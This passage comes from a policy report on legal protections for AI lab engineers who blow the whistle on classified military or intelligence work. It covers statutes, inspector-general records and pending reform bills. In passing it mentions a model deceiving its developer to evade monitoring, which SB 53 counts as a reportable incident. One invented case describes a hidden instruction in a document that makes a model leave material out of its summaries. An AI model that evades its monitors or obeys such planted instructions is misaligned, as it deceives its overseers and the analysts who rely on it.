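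A clear breach is harder to find. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in an AI policy database, notes that the directive applies mainly to the government, so the engineer would usually be reporting an official, not her lab. The directive also covers only weapon systems, and a model that suggests targets to an officer may not be part of one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where the directive places AI agents that plan operations and propose actions to commanders. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported.

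Fielding a weapon without the senior review may not violate the directive, because officials can waive the review. Breaking Defense found that by 2019 no weapon had been required to go through it. The standard of human judgment is just as hard to apply. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting.

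The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out about the 2012 version, and the 2023 revision didn't add such a requirement. Yet a department official told NOTUS in 2026 that the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The statement describes the text poorly, but an engineer who relied on it to conclude that the directive requires human approval could argue that her mistake was reasonable.

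The directive may change soon, if it hasn't already. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says it was last revised in January 2023. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, due by 3 September 2026, but as of early December the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change US policy. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

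The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the review process into statute, which would settle the argument over the word "rule". The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would also require weapons to record how they select targets, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. Investigators could then check an engineer's account against these records.

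### What California and New York add

State law can fill some of the gaps. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is a transparency law for "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" and have extra duties. In January 2026 LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. The list has probably grown since, because newer models generally take more computing power to train.

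SB 53 added a section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), to California's already broad whistleblower law. New York relies on its general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law.

| | California's general law | SB 53's added section | New York's general law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | Any employee | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and many independent contractors |
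| What can they report? | A violation of law | A danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public |
| Who outside the company can receive it? | A government or law enforcement agency | California's attorney general or a federal authority | A public body, usually after the employee has tried to tell the employer |

SB 53's danger clause will rarely cover concerns about military work. A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also be helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, doing something without meaningful human supervision that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or escaping control. As LawAI notes, the definition leaves out an attack that a person directs the model to carry out, however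 large. It also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows, and a California State Assembly analysis lists that exclusion among the amendments to the bill.

The rest of SB 53 is more useful to whistleblowers. Large developers must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An employee who learns that her lab has hidden such an incident can report a violation of state law without proving that anyone was about to get hurt.

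California's general whistleblower law may matter most to an engineer working on a prototype. It covers reports to a government agency about violations of federal law, whatever kind of agreement the company has with its customer. If a lab fired her for reporting falsified tests to the Defense Department's inspector general, she could sue in California even if a court decided that section 4701 does not cover "other transactions". An employee who sues under SB 53 can also ask for a temporary order against the lab while her case continues, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage her colleagues from speaking up.

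LawAI points out that these rights apply only to people employed under California law and exclude contractors, whom labs often hire for safety testing. They may also not cover an engineer posted to a military base, because many state laws do not apply on land under exclusive federal jurisdiction. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit.

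New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower section of its own, but employees can report violations of these new duties under section 740. That section already protects warnings of danger, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. This test is far easier for an engineer employed in New York to meet than SB 53's.

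No state can permit an employee to disclose classified facts, because the federal government controls that information and federal law overrides conflicting state law. SB 53 bars the developer from punishing her, but it does not release her from her agreement with the United States or protect her from prosecution. SB 53 lets her report to California's attorney general, whose office may have nobody cleared to hear classified information. She can take the classified part to an inspector general, who should qualify as a "federal authority" under SB 53, and still rely on state law if the lab fires her. The federal government could, however, claim the state secrets privilege in her lawsuit.

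### Reporting inside the lab

SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal process through which employees can anonymously report catastrophic risks and violations of the act. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes these duties, none of which accounts for classified work.

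An ordinary reporting system cannot hold classified text, so an engineer who typed secret details into an online form would be committing a security violation, even if the form promised anonymity. The staff who read the reports and most of the directors may also lack clearance. On a project with four cleared engineers, an anonymous complaint does little to hide who wrote it.

The labs' general policies do not solve this. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, but naming a contact in a policy does not give that person a clearance or a need to know. Public documents do not make clear whether any lab has a separate procedure for cleared staff. A company with a facility clearance must have a security officer, who can tell an engineer which managers are cleared for her project. But that officer's job is to protect secrets, and reporting a fraud to him may not be protected under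 section 4701.

The safest internal report is short and unclassified: "I have a concern about test results on a government project and need to speak to a cleared investigator." LawAI notes that SB 53 lets an employee use the internal channel in good faith but protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe what she reports. An employee who reports a sincere hunch could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if the lab identified and punished her.

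### A misreported test on a military prototype

The next three cases are invented. In the first, an engineer with a security clearance in California works on a model that identifies vehicles for an ordinary military office. The agreement requires a test on 1,000 images. The model gets 780 right, or 78 per cent. Her manager drops 200 night-time images, of which the model got 60 right, and reports 720 out of 800, or 90 per cent, as the result of the full test.

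She should take both sets of figures to the Defense Department's inspector general through a secure channel. Her report counts as disclosing a violation of law, and she doesn't need to prove that anyone is in danger. If the lab was paid for passing the test, she may also have a case under the False Claims Act.

The weak point in her case is the agreement. If it is an "other transaction", the lab will argue that section 4701 does not apply, so the California claim is worth having. The lab may also say that the office had agreed to leave out the night images. She should therefore ask the inspector general to obtain the test plan and any later changes to it, because a single email from the customer could show that what looked like fraud was an accurate report of a narrower test.

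### An apparently unlawful search at the NSA

A second engineer helps NSA analysts use her lab's model to search intercepted messages. She sees an analyst ask it for everything involving a named American, and the only reason given in the log is "personal". The rules for such searches normally require a foreign intelligence purpose.

Section 3234 covers her report because it concerns a violation of law, and the report also appears to meet the definition of an urgent concern. She can take it to the inspector general of the NSA, the Department of Defense or the intelligence community (ICIG), and say whether she also wants it to reach the intelligence committees. She should avoid the FBI and the Armed Services Committees, because Section 3234 does not list them as recipients.

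The search may turn out to be lawful. The analyst might have had an authorisation that the whistleblower wasn't cleared to see, and filled in the log carelessly. The whistleblower is still protected if she reasonably believed the search was unlawful, so she should report what she saw and when, without claiming to know that no authorisation existed. If the model ran the search itself while carrying out a broader instruction, the agency may describe it as a malfunction. She could then report mismanagement, which under section 3234 need not be "gross".

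An employee's protection is weakest after she makes a report. If the lab moves her to other work, she cannot sue under section 3234, and the NSA has no clear power to make the lab reverse the move.

### A known flaw and a suspected use

The third employee is a safety researcher with no clearance. She has found that a hidden instruction in a document can make her lab's model leave out part of the document when summarising it. She has read that the military uses the model on classified networks, and she suspects that analysts there give it captured documents. Nobody will tell her whether that is true.

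She is free to report the flaw because she found it in unclassified work. She can give the Defense Department's inspector general the model version, the steps that reproduce the fault and how often it occurs. She can also warn that if analysts use this version to summarise documents from an adversary, the adversary may be able to hide things from them. The inspector general can find out whether analysts use it this way. She should not press cleared colleagues for confirmation, since answering could be a crime for them and would give her information she has no right to have.

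Section 4701 does not require a clearance, but her evidence of danger is incomplete. Under the *Chambers* test, a lab could call the harm speculative because she cannot show that anyone uses the model in this way. Her case is much stronger if she can show that the lab falsely told the department it had tested for this kind of attack and found no problem. She would then be reporting a false statement, and would not need to show how the military uses the model.

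She may never find out whether she was right. If the use is classified, an investigator who confirms her suspicion cannot tell her. She also cannot know whether the department has stopped using the version if the lab still offers it to the public.

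## How often do the protections work?

Inspectors general uphold few of the reprisal complaints they investigate, and in the years with full counts they investigated only about a third of those they received. The figures are incomplete, and none covers AI labs separately. They also include little about what a successful complainant gets, which matters as much to an engineer as her chance of winning.

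### Complaints against defence contractors

The DoD Office of Inspector General closed nine reprisal investigations from April to September 2025 and upheld one, against the manufacturer Honeywell, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The report's account of these cases doesn't include how many contractor employees complained or how long the investigations took.

The nine cases include complaints from soldiers and civil servants. Military officers who accused senior officials brought three of the eight failed cases, so contractor staff brought at most six of the nine. Contractor staff won one case, but they brought too few for an engineer to judge her odds with much confidence.

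An employee who wins the investigation can still wait many months for her job or her pay. Section 4701 gives the head of the agency 30 days to order a remedy or refuse one. The Air Force appears to have missed that deadline in the Honeywell case, since it was still reviewing the findings in August 2025 and the matter remained open at the end of September. An earlier finding against another contractor, L.C. Industries, was also unresolved in August because of a pending lawsuit, at least ten months after the inspector general's report.

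Service members did better with complaints that a superior had tried to stop them from contacting Congress or an inspector general. The office upheld two of four. In one, a Navy captain had told an officer in a letter not to communicate with "other entities". A written order is easier to prove than a manager's motive, which the investigator has to establish in a reprisal case.

In the six months to March 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General concluded 15 investigations into reprisal, misconduct by senior officials and restrictions on service members. The summary of its *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) does not give a separate figure for reprisal.

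A recent case resembles what could happen to an engineer whom a lab places in a military office. DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) describes a complaint that a government official told the contractor Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services to take an employee off a contract. The employee had made protected disclosures during a Navy investigation of that official. The office's short description does not include the finding.

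### Complaints in the intelligence agencies

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community completed six reprisal investigations and partly upheld one complaint, from an ODNI employee (*Semiannual Report*, 2026). The only complaint from a contractor employee failed. That person alleged that two ODNI employees had cut off computer access, blocked a polygraph test and recommended that the main contractor end his or her contract. The file numbers suggest that four of the six cases, including this one, began in 2023 and so took roughly two years or more.

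External review is also slow. In six months, the office received five new requests, closed three and had 28 under evaluation. At that rate, it would need more than four years to clear the 28, even if nobody else applied. The published figures don't show whether any of the three complainants won. In February 2026 the office moved the programme to its lawyers, partly to speed up decisions.

According to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, a panel considers whether the agency's original decision was a "clear error". In American courts, a decision generally stands under that test unless the reviewer is firmly convinced it was wrong. A panel that applied the test the same way could think a complainant was probably right and still reject her case.

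The office also received seven complaints under the ICWPA and sent none of them to Congress. It decided that three were not urgent concerns and that two complainants were ineligible. One complainant withdrew, and one case was still open.

One of the ineligible complaints alleged that a defence contractor had used top-secret information to make supposedly unclassified reports and had sold them to foreign militaries. The ICIG did not decide whether this was an urgent concern, because the complainant's employer was not an intelligence contractor. The office referred the matter to the Department of Defense's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. An engineer whose lab supplies only a military office outside the intelligence community would probably get the same response.

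### Where "one in 190" comes from

The best-known figure on intelligence whistleblowers is that only one in 190 won a reprisal complaint. It comes from a February 2018 article in The Daily Beast, which had seen internal memos from an unfinished ICIG inspection. The inspectors had counted the reprisal allegations that the inspectors general of the CIA, NSA, DIA, NGA, NRO and ODNI received from 2010 through 2016.

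The six offices investigated 61 of the 190 allegations. They found 57 unsubstantiated and upheld one, at the DIA, after 742 days. The other three investigations were presumably unfinished. The NSA's inspector general investigated 12 of 56 allegations. The CIA's investigated 13 of 62 and sent 21 to other offices, mainly the one that handles discrimination complaints, so some of those 21 may not have been whistleblower cases.

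The count is also old, starting almost three years before PPD-19 and ending before Congress barred intelligence contractors from firing whistleblowers. It shows how the agencies' investigators treated complaints at the time, but it's weak evidence about a lab engineer's chances under section 3234.

Wayne Stone, then the acting ICIG, halted the inspection in April 2017 after learning that one of the six inspectors, a CIA officer, was suing the CIA over an alleged reprisal. This was a real conflict of interest, and according to one source the officer had written a memo that later leaked. But Rob Johnson, a former deputy ICIG, told The Daily Beast that a single inspector could do almost nothing to contaminate a report based on verifiable numbers. According to a memo, the team had also been pressed in the opposite direction, when the office's general counsel urged it at a planning meeting to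 finish quickly and confirm that PPD-19 was working. The counts are probably sound, but the inspection never produced a final report that the agencies could answer.

The inspectors found several reasons even a good complaint might fail. The agencies had no clear standard of proof for reprisal cases, and most of their investigation manuals barely covered them. Inspectors general were judged mainly on the money they saved, while a successful whistleblower could cost the government back pay and legal fees.

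External review has worked at least once. An NSA employee alleged that the agency's inspector general, George Ellard, had punished him for reporting wasteful spending on a conference. The Department of Defense's inspector general ruled against the employee, but the first external panel to decide a reprisal case reversed the decision. The NSA's director then fired Ellard, according to The Daily Beast. An investigator at the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, said the case made other inspectors general less supportive of PPD-19, because they had expected a manager to be the first person caught under it.

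### What the Government Accountability Office found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published an outside review of the civilian counterpart of section 4701, *Contractor Whistleblower Protections Pilot Program*, in 2017. It examined how the inspectors general of the Commerce, Homeland Security, Interior and State departments ran the program from 2013 to 2015, when it was still a trial.

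The National Law Review reported that inspectors general investigated 44 of 127 reprisal complaints and upheld none of those they had finished investigating. They also failed to send many of their findings to the agency head, although the law required it. This matters because the agency head can order a company to reinstate an employee, who otherwise has to sue. Some contractors didn't know the scheme existed.

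David Colapinto, a lawyer for whistleblowers, called this a "zero for 44" record and a complete failure in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *GAO Finds That Pilot Government Contractor Whistleblower Program A "Complete Failure"*. His count is slightly unfair because some of the 44 investigations were still open, but that would give an engineer little reassurance.

GAO's *NASA Contractor Whistleblowers* (2018) bears more directly on defence work, because NASA's contractors came under the same statute as the Department of Defense's. NASA's contractors and grantees filed 48 reprisal complaints from 2008 through June 2017. NASA's inspector general dealt with all 48, but GAO found that NASA then never decided within the required 30 days during that period whether a reprisal had occurred. The Honeywell case suggests that the Department of Defense has a similar problem.

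In 2020 the GAO reported on the inspectors general of five intelligence agencies and the ICIG. Over two years they had received 5,794 complaints of all kinds and opened 960 investigations. By August 2019 they had closed 873 of these, in an average of 113 to 410 days depending on the office. The other 87 had been open for an average of 589 days. These figures don't measure how often reprisal complaints succeed.

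### John Reidy's warning

John Reidy worked for CIA contractors, and his job included finding and managing informants in Iran. In 2008 he began warning of a serious failure in how the agency communicated with its informants. According to his heavily redacted complaint, he learned in 2010 that the "nightmare scenario" he had described had come true.

After Reidy raised the problem, he lost his place on a subcontract with SAIC. In November 2011 his employer dismissed him, citing a conflict of interest with his side business. Reidy believed the real reason was his warning.

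Yahoo News reported in November 2018 that Iran had broken into the communications system and that the damage had spread to other countries. It also reported that more than two dozen CIA sources died in China in 2011 and 2012. Two former officials who knew of Reidy's complaint told Yahoo News that he had identified the weakness that eventually compromised the whole system. Their account supports his warning, but it doesn't show why he lost his job. Outsiders can't easily test either explanation because so much of the file is secret.

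Reidy used official channels. He went to the CIA's inspector general and congressional investigators, and by 2015 he had also appealed to the ICIG. Public accounts do not establish how that appeal ended, and no ruling in his favour appears to have become public.

Reidy's employer fired him 11 months before PPD-19 and more than six years before the law that barred intelligence contractors from such dismissals. An engineer in his position would now have a stronger legal claim but would still depend on inspectors general to uphold it.

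### Who runs the watchdog offices?

An inspector general has to be willing to make findings that embarrass the government. President Trump fired 17 inspectors general in January 2025, according to NOTUS's *Inspectors General Are Seeing More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Under Trump*. One was Robert Storch, the Department of Defense's inspector general. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, and Trump gave neither.

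Storch and seven other inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington held that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general, because the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again. On that reasoning, the law can delay a dismissal and force a president to explain it, but gives an inspector general little job security.

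*Undoing Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that several of Trump's removals of inspectors general were closely tied to critical reports or to their duty to pass whistleblower disclosures to Congress. Timing alone doesn't prove a motive, but when Trump removed Michael Atkinson as intelligence community inspector general in April 2020, he publicly criticised Atkinson for taking the Ukraine complaint to Congress.

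Steven Stebbins was the Department of Defense's acting inspector general after Storch's dismissal. By May 2026, Platte Moring held the post and Christopher Fox was the ICIG. Both serve under the president who dismissed Storch and Atkinson. This gives an engineer reason to worry about their independence, though it isn't evidence that either man has mishandled a case. Fox gave Congress an outline of the complaint about his own director, Tulsi Gabbard (Bertrand, 2026).

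The dismissals also affect external review, because most panel members are inspectors general from other departments. Trump dismissed the inspectors general at Defense, State and Energy, who were all eligible to serve. Their successors now decide appeals from intelligence employees as well as complaints in their own departments.

Fox's office, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG), has a legal right to see any relevant information in the intelligence community, but it cannot directly search most records outside ODNI. It says it must often request them through parts of an agency that may be close to the people under investigation, or even led by them, and warns that this creates opportunities for concealment. If an engineer relies on the ICIG because she distrusts her customer, that customer may still be supplying the evidence.

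These changes do not seem to have stopped people from complaining. NOTUS found that the Energy Department's inspector general opened nine times as many retaliation cases in the first year of Trump's second term as in the last year of the Biden administration. Managers may be retaliating more, employees may be quicker to complain, or the office may be opening a larger share of cases.

### What the figures cannot show

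The main counts cover different people and different stages of the process:

| Whose complaints | Period | Received | Investigated | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor staff, soldiers and civil servants at the Department of Defense | April–September 2025 | Not given | 9 closed | 1 |
| Intelligence staff who went to the ICIG | October 2025–March 2026 | Not given | 6 completed | 1, in part |
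| Contractor staff at civilian departments | 2013–2015 | 127 | 44 | None of those completed |
| Staff of six intelligence agencies | 2010–2016 | 190 | 61 | 1 |

Nobody knows how many of the complaints deserved to succeed, so a low success rate alone doesn't show that investigators are unfair. Some people complain about a dismissal that had nothing to do with their report, and others reported something the law doesn't cover. But the results are so consistently poor across agencies and years that weak complaints seem unlikely to be the whole explanation. Inspectors and the GAO also found missing standards and late decisions, which would defeat some strong complaints.

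The official counts also leave out some successes. Employees may settle with the company before the inspector general reports, often on confidential terms, or win in court under section 4701 or the False Claims Act. Staff of intelligence contractors have fewer ways to win outside the official process, so the counts probably describe their prospects more accurately than those of other employees.

No count includes the engineer who sees something wrong and says nothing. If the protections deter managers from retaliating, that success is invisible too.

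As of early December 2026, no public reprisal case appears to involve an AI lab's classified work, but this is weak evidence that no reprisal has occurred. Most of the labs' agreements for classified networks date from 2026, and a complaint that took as long as the ICIG's recent cases would not produce a finding until 2028. The Department of Defense's inspector general names the company when it publishes a successful contractor complaint, but its latest full report gives no details of failed ones, so a lab engineer could lose a complaint without the public learning of it.

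## What would the proposed reforms change?

The House and Senate have each passed their own version of a bill that would close several gaps in section 4701. The versions differ on whether to protect the staff of intelligence contractors, who cannot sue under section 3234 when a company punishes them for whistleblowing. A separate bill would protect whistleblowers across the AI industry. Neither bill deals with the loss of a security clearance.

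### What every version of the contractor bill would do

The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act began as S. 874, which the U.S. Senate passed on 29 April 2026. The House received it on 4 May but left it at the desk without sending it to a committee. On 21 May the Senate passed a near copy, S. 4631, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces. The two bills put the same waiver rule in different paragraphs of section 4701, so the second seems to correct a drafting error. The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on 20 July, as the Congressional Record (2026) shows.

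All three versions would protect an employee who refuses an order that would require breaking a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant. Section 4701 currently protects reports, so an engineer who refuses to sign a false test certificate without reporting it to anyone on the law's list may have no claim if the lab fires her.

The new protection is weaker for employees who refuse an order than for those who report wrongdoing. An employee who reports needs only a reasonable belief, but the clause on refusals doesn't contain those words. Read literally, it protects her only if the order was actually unlawful. An engineer who isn't sure would be safer if she also reported the order, because the reasonable-belief test would then apply to her report. The clause would not protect her if she refused an order that was lawful but reckless, such as an instruction to loosen a model's filters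 under an "any lawful use" agreement.

The bills would also stop a company from defending a reprisal on the grounds that an official gave it a binding order. Under the new wording, no executive branch official would have authority to request a reprisal, and the head of the agency could propose disciplinary action against an official who requested one. If an officer asked a lab to remove an engineer from his office after she complained about him, the lab could no longer claim that it had to obey. She would still have to show that her complaint contributed to the request, and the officer might blame the quality of her work. The rule also wouldn't apply to an official who revokes her clearance, because he has not asked the company to do anything.

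Employees already cannot sign away their "rights and remedies". The bills would add "forum" to that list and expressly rule out agreements to use private arbitration that are signed before a dispute arises. A lab could not then use a clause in an engineer's employment contract to keep her case from a jury. This would help lab staff more than the bill on nondisclosure agreements that Government Executive described, which would give rights to federal employees.

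Former employees would be covered if they made their report before they left. A lab that dismissed a whistleblower and then warned other companies against hiring her would risk a claim. But an engineer who resigned in protest and went to an inspector general a week later would not be covered, even though the lab could damage her career in the same way.

The bills also count a contractor or subcontractor itself as a "protected individual." A small AI company that supplies its model through a larger one could complain if the larger company dropped it for reporting fraud. A lab might even argue that the department may not punish it for giving evidence to Congress, the risk Jessica Tillipman saw in the November executive order. But the lab would have difficulty getting a remedy, because section 4701 provides for orders against contractors and the bills add none against the government.

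Employers would face more claims and more jury trials. The extra burden on labs should be modest, because employees can already sue labs with ordinary defence contracts under section 4701, and an inspector general can still reject a frivolous complaint. None of the three versions has a starting date, so the changes would probably apply only to reprisals after the president signs the bill.

### Would it cover intelligence contractors?

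S. 874 and S. 4631 would delete the exceptions for intelligence work from section 4701 and from its civilian counterpart, section 4712. They also name elements of the intelligence community in their definition of a protected individual. H.R. 5578 does neither, so the exceptions would remain.

Under its text, the House bill, H.R. 5578, does not cover people who work for intelligence contractors. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reports this correctly, but the National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) says that both the House and Senate bills end the exemption for these workers.

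Suppose a lab moves an engineer on an NSA contract to routine work after she reports an unlawful search. At present she has to use the PPD-19 complaint process, in which nobody has clear power to make the lab reverse the move. Under the Senate's text, she could complain to the Department of Defense's inspector general, and the department could order the lab to restore her old work. If 210 days passed without an order, she could sue. She could also make protected reports to the Justice Department and the Government Accountability Office, which section 3234 does not list.

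The Senate's text would also extend section 4701 to engineers whose lab supplies only an armed service's intelligence branch, who may currently fall outside both that section and section 3234. Engineers on mixed projects would no longer need to know whether their company has a secret intelligence contract. Staff of CIA contractors would come under section 4712, because the CIA is not part of the Department of Defense.

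The Senate texts oddly list intelligence agencies, alongside state governments, as examples of contractors and grantees, so a court might question whether Congress meant to include the agencies' own employees. The answer would not affect a lab engineer's protection, because her company is a contractor and the reforms would remove the exception that now excludes her.

The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2018) reports disagreement over whether the protections for intelligence contractors' employees were sufficient. The best argument for excluding these employees from section 4701 is secrecy. Even the existence of a contract may be classified, and exchanging evidence before trial could reveal what an agency is working on. But the government can already use the state secrets privilege to keep such evidence out of court, and the False Claims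 Act has no general exclusion for intelligence work. Secrecy may be a good reason to end a particular lawsuit, but it is a weaker reason to bar all of them, including one that an engineer could prove from unclassified emails and her personnel file.

Both speakers in the House on 20 July supported H.R. 5578, and neither raised this argument or mentioned intelligence contractors. Eric Burlison, who managed the bill, cited a finding by the housing department's inspector general that weak protections had discouraged contractors from coming forward.

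### The House sends S. 4631 back

The House took up S. 4631 on 30 November. Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026) listed it "as amended", under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. Representatives Glenn Grothman and Suhas Subramanyam both spoke for it, and the chair announced that the ayes had won the voice vote. Grothman then objected that too few members were present, which postponed the decision, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Grothman had moved the bill himself, so his objection looks like a routine way to get a recorded vote, not a sign of opposition.

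The House passed the amended bill on 2 December, apparently without a recorded vote after all. It now returns to the Senate, which must accept the changes before the bill can go to the president (Bureaucracy Times, *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote*, 2026). S. 4631 was not among the five measures in the Senate's message to the House the next morning (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, *Floor Activity Summary*, 2026).

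Neither news outlet describes the amendment. In July the House adopted almost all of the Senate's wording except the parts on intelligence contractors, so the amendment may well remove those parts from S. 4631. If it does, senators can accept a bill that leaves the legal position of NSA contractors' staff unchanged, or send it back again. They have little time to send it back, because the House next meets for legislative business on 8 December and the bill will lapse if the chambers have not agreed on one text when this Congress ends in early January.

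### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, would protect people for what they report about AI, regardless of who buys their employer's products. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties.

| | Contractor bill (Senate version) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | Staff of federal contractors and grantees, and former staff who reported before leaving | Current and former employees and independent contractors of any business |
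| What can they report? | Wrongdoing connected with a federal contract or grant, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, or a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system |
| Who outside the company can receive it? | The recipients that section 4701 lists now | A regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress |
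| Who inside the company can receive it? | Staff responsible for dealing with misconduct | The same staff, and any supervisor of the employee |
| Where does a reprisal complaint go first? | An inspector general | The Department of Labor |
| When can the employee sue? | After a denial, or 210 days without an order | After 180 days without a final decision |
| What can she recover? | Her job, back pay, compensation and legal costs | Her job, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs |

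The AI bill would avoid two of the largest gaps in present law. An engineer would not need to show that her lab has a "contract", so it would not matter if the lab worked under an other transaction agreement instead. The bill also has no exception for intelligence work, so an engineer on an NSA project could sue her lab.

The bill covers a wider range of dangers than section 4701 because it includes dangers to national security. A researcher could report that her lab had ignored a flaw that might let an adversary deceive a military model, without having to argue that the flaw endangered the public. But the danger must still be "substantial and specific", so courts would probably reject speculative warnings, as they do under existing whistleblower laws.

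In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin points out that the bill also does not cover reports that a company broke its own safety rules. She wants Congress to add them, and gives OpenAI's rushed testing of its GPT-4 Omni model as an example. A lab might respond to such a clause by writing vaguer rules, but it would have little incentive to do so, because it would be liable only for punishing the person who reported a violation, not for the violation itself.

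The AI bill is poorly suited to classified work. It protects only a "lawful act" and never mentions classified information, so it would not protect an engineer who described a secret project to an uncleared supervisor. It also doesn't name inspectors general, who are usually the safest recipients for a classified report. An inspector general's office that investigates crimes would probably count as a law enforcement agency, but the engineer might have to argue that in court.

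The complaint procedure has similar problems. Labor Department investigators may have no access to the engineer's project, and the department must notify every person she names. She would have to write her complaint in unclassified terms. She would also have only 90 days to file it, because the bill uses the procedure from a law for airline workers, whereas section 4701 allows three years.

The bill does not deal with clearance reprisals either. Its ban applies to employers, and the official who revokes a contractor employee's clearance is not her employer. An engineer could argue that her lab broke the ban by making a false security report about her. But if the government then revoked her clearance, the lab could rely on *Egan*, as Raytheon did.

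The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not appear to have become law. Like the contractor bill, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. If its sponsors reintroduce it, they could fix its most obvious fault for classified work by adding inspectors general to the list of those who can receive disclosures.

### Could Congress let courts review a revocation?

Congress could amend section 3341(j), the existing ban on clearance reprisals, to include an express right to sue. The opinions in *Egan* and *Lee* both left some room for such a law.

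The most serious objection is that Congress may be unable to give judges part of the president's control over secrets if that control comes from the Constitution. Officials who feared lawsuits might also let people they have doubts about keep their access.

Congress could reduce both problems by allowing courts to award money but not to restore a clearance. A judge would decide whether an official had retaliated, as judges do in other reprisal cases, and the government would still decide who holds a clearance. An official who revoked a clearance out of caution would risk public money rather than the exposure of a secret. The government would probably challenge even this law, given the position it took in the Zaid appeal.

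Retaliation would also be hard to prove. Any doubt counts against the employee in a clearance decision, so an agency could nearly always say that it would have revoked her clearance anyway. Congress could tell courts to compare the whistleblower with other people who had committed the same breach. If only the whistleblower lost her clearance, a judge could infer retaliation without deciding whether any of them was trustworthy.

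A narrower law could leave the revocation in place and only make a lab pay damages for reporting an employee in reprisal. This would undo much of *Johnson* and raise fewer constitutional problems, because courts would judge only the company's conduct. However, an honest manager might hesitate to report a real breach by a known whistleblower. Congress could protect such managers by limiting liability to knowingly false reports, as in *Rattigan*, but the law would then not cover reports that were true but selective.

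### Binding decisions by review panels

An intelligence agency can refuse an external review panel's recommendation, even after the panel has found a reprisal. If Congress made the panels' decisions binding, a complainant who won would no longer need the agreement of the agency that had rejected her case.

Agency heads would object that they are responsible for their agency's secrets, while a panel of inspectors general from other departments is not. The objection is fair if a panel could order the NSA to readmit someone the agency distrusts, but it has less force against an order for back pay or legal costs. Congress could make the financial orders binding and leave decisions about access to the agency head, or it could let the president overrule a panel in writing, with notice to the intelligence committees. Either arrangement would intrude less on presidential power than court review,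 because the panels belong to the executive branch.

A binding decision would still do little for lab staff unless the law also bound the company. Congress could bind the company by copying the remedies in section 4701 into section 3234, with or without a right to sue.

A panel also has to convene before it can issue a binding decision, and the ICIG has a long backlog of requests. A deadline for deciding whether to convene a panel might help more complainants than a change in the panel's powers. The office would need extra staff, because otherwise it might meet the deadline by refusing more requests.

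### Lawyers who can hear the whole complaint

An engineer whose concern involves classified information often cannot tell her lawyer what happened. Congress could require the government to keep a list of lawyers who already have clearances and experience with whistleblowers, and to give the engineer's lawyer access to the material her complaint concerns.

Every extra person who knows a secret adds some risk, and agencies would say that a need to know should come from the mission, not from an employment dispute. But courts already arrange clearances for defence lawyers in criminal cases. A lawyer on the list would face the same penalties for a leak as the engineer, and would see only the papers in one case, not the whole programme. The proposal would also help protect secrets, because an employee with no lawyer to ask is more likely to disclose something by mistake.

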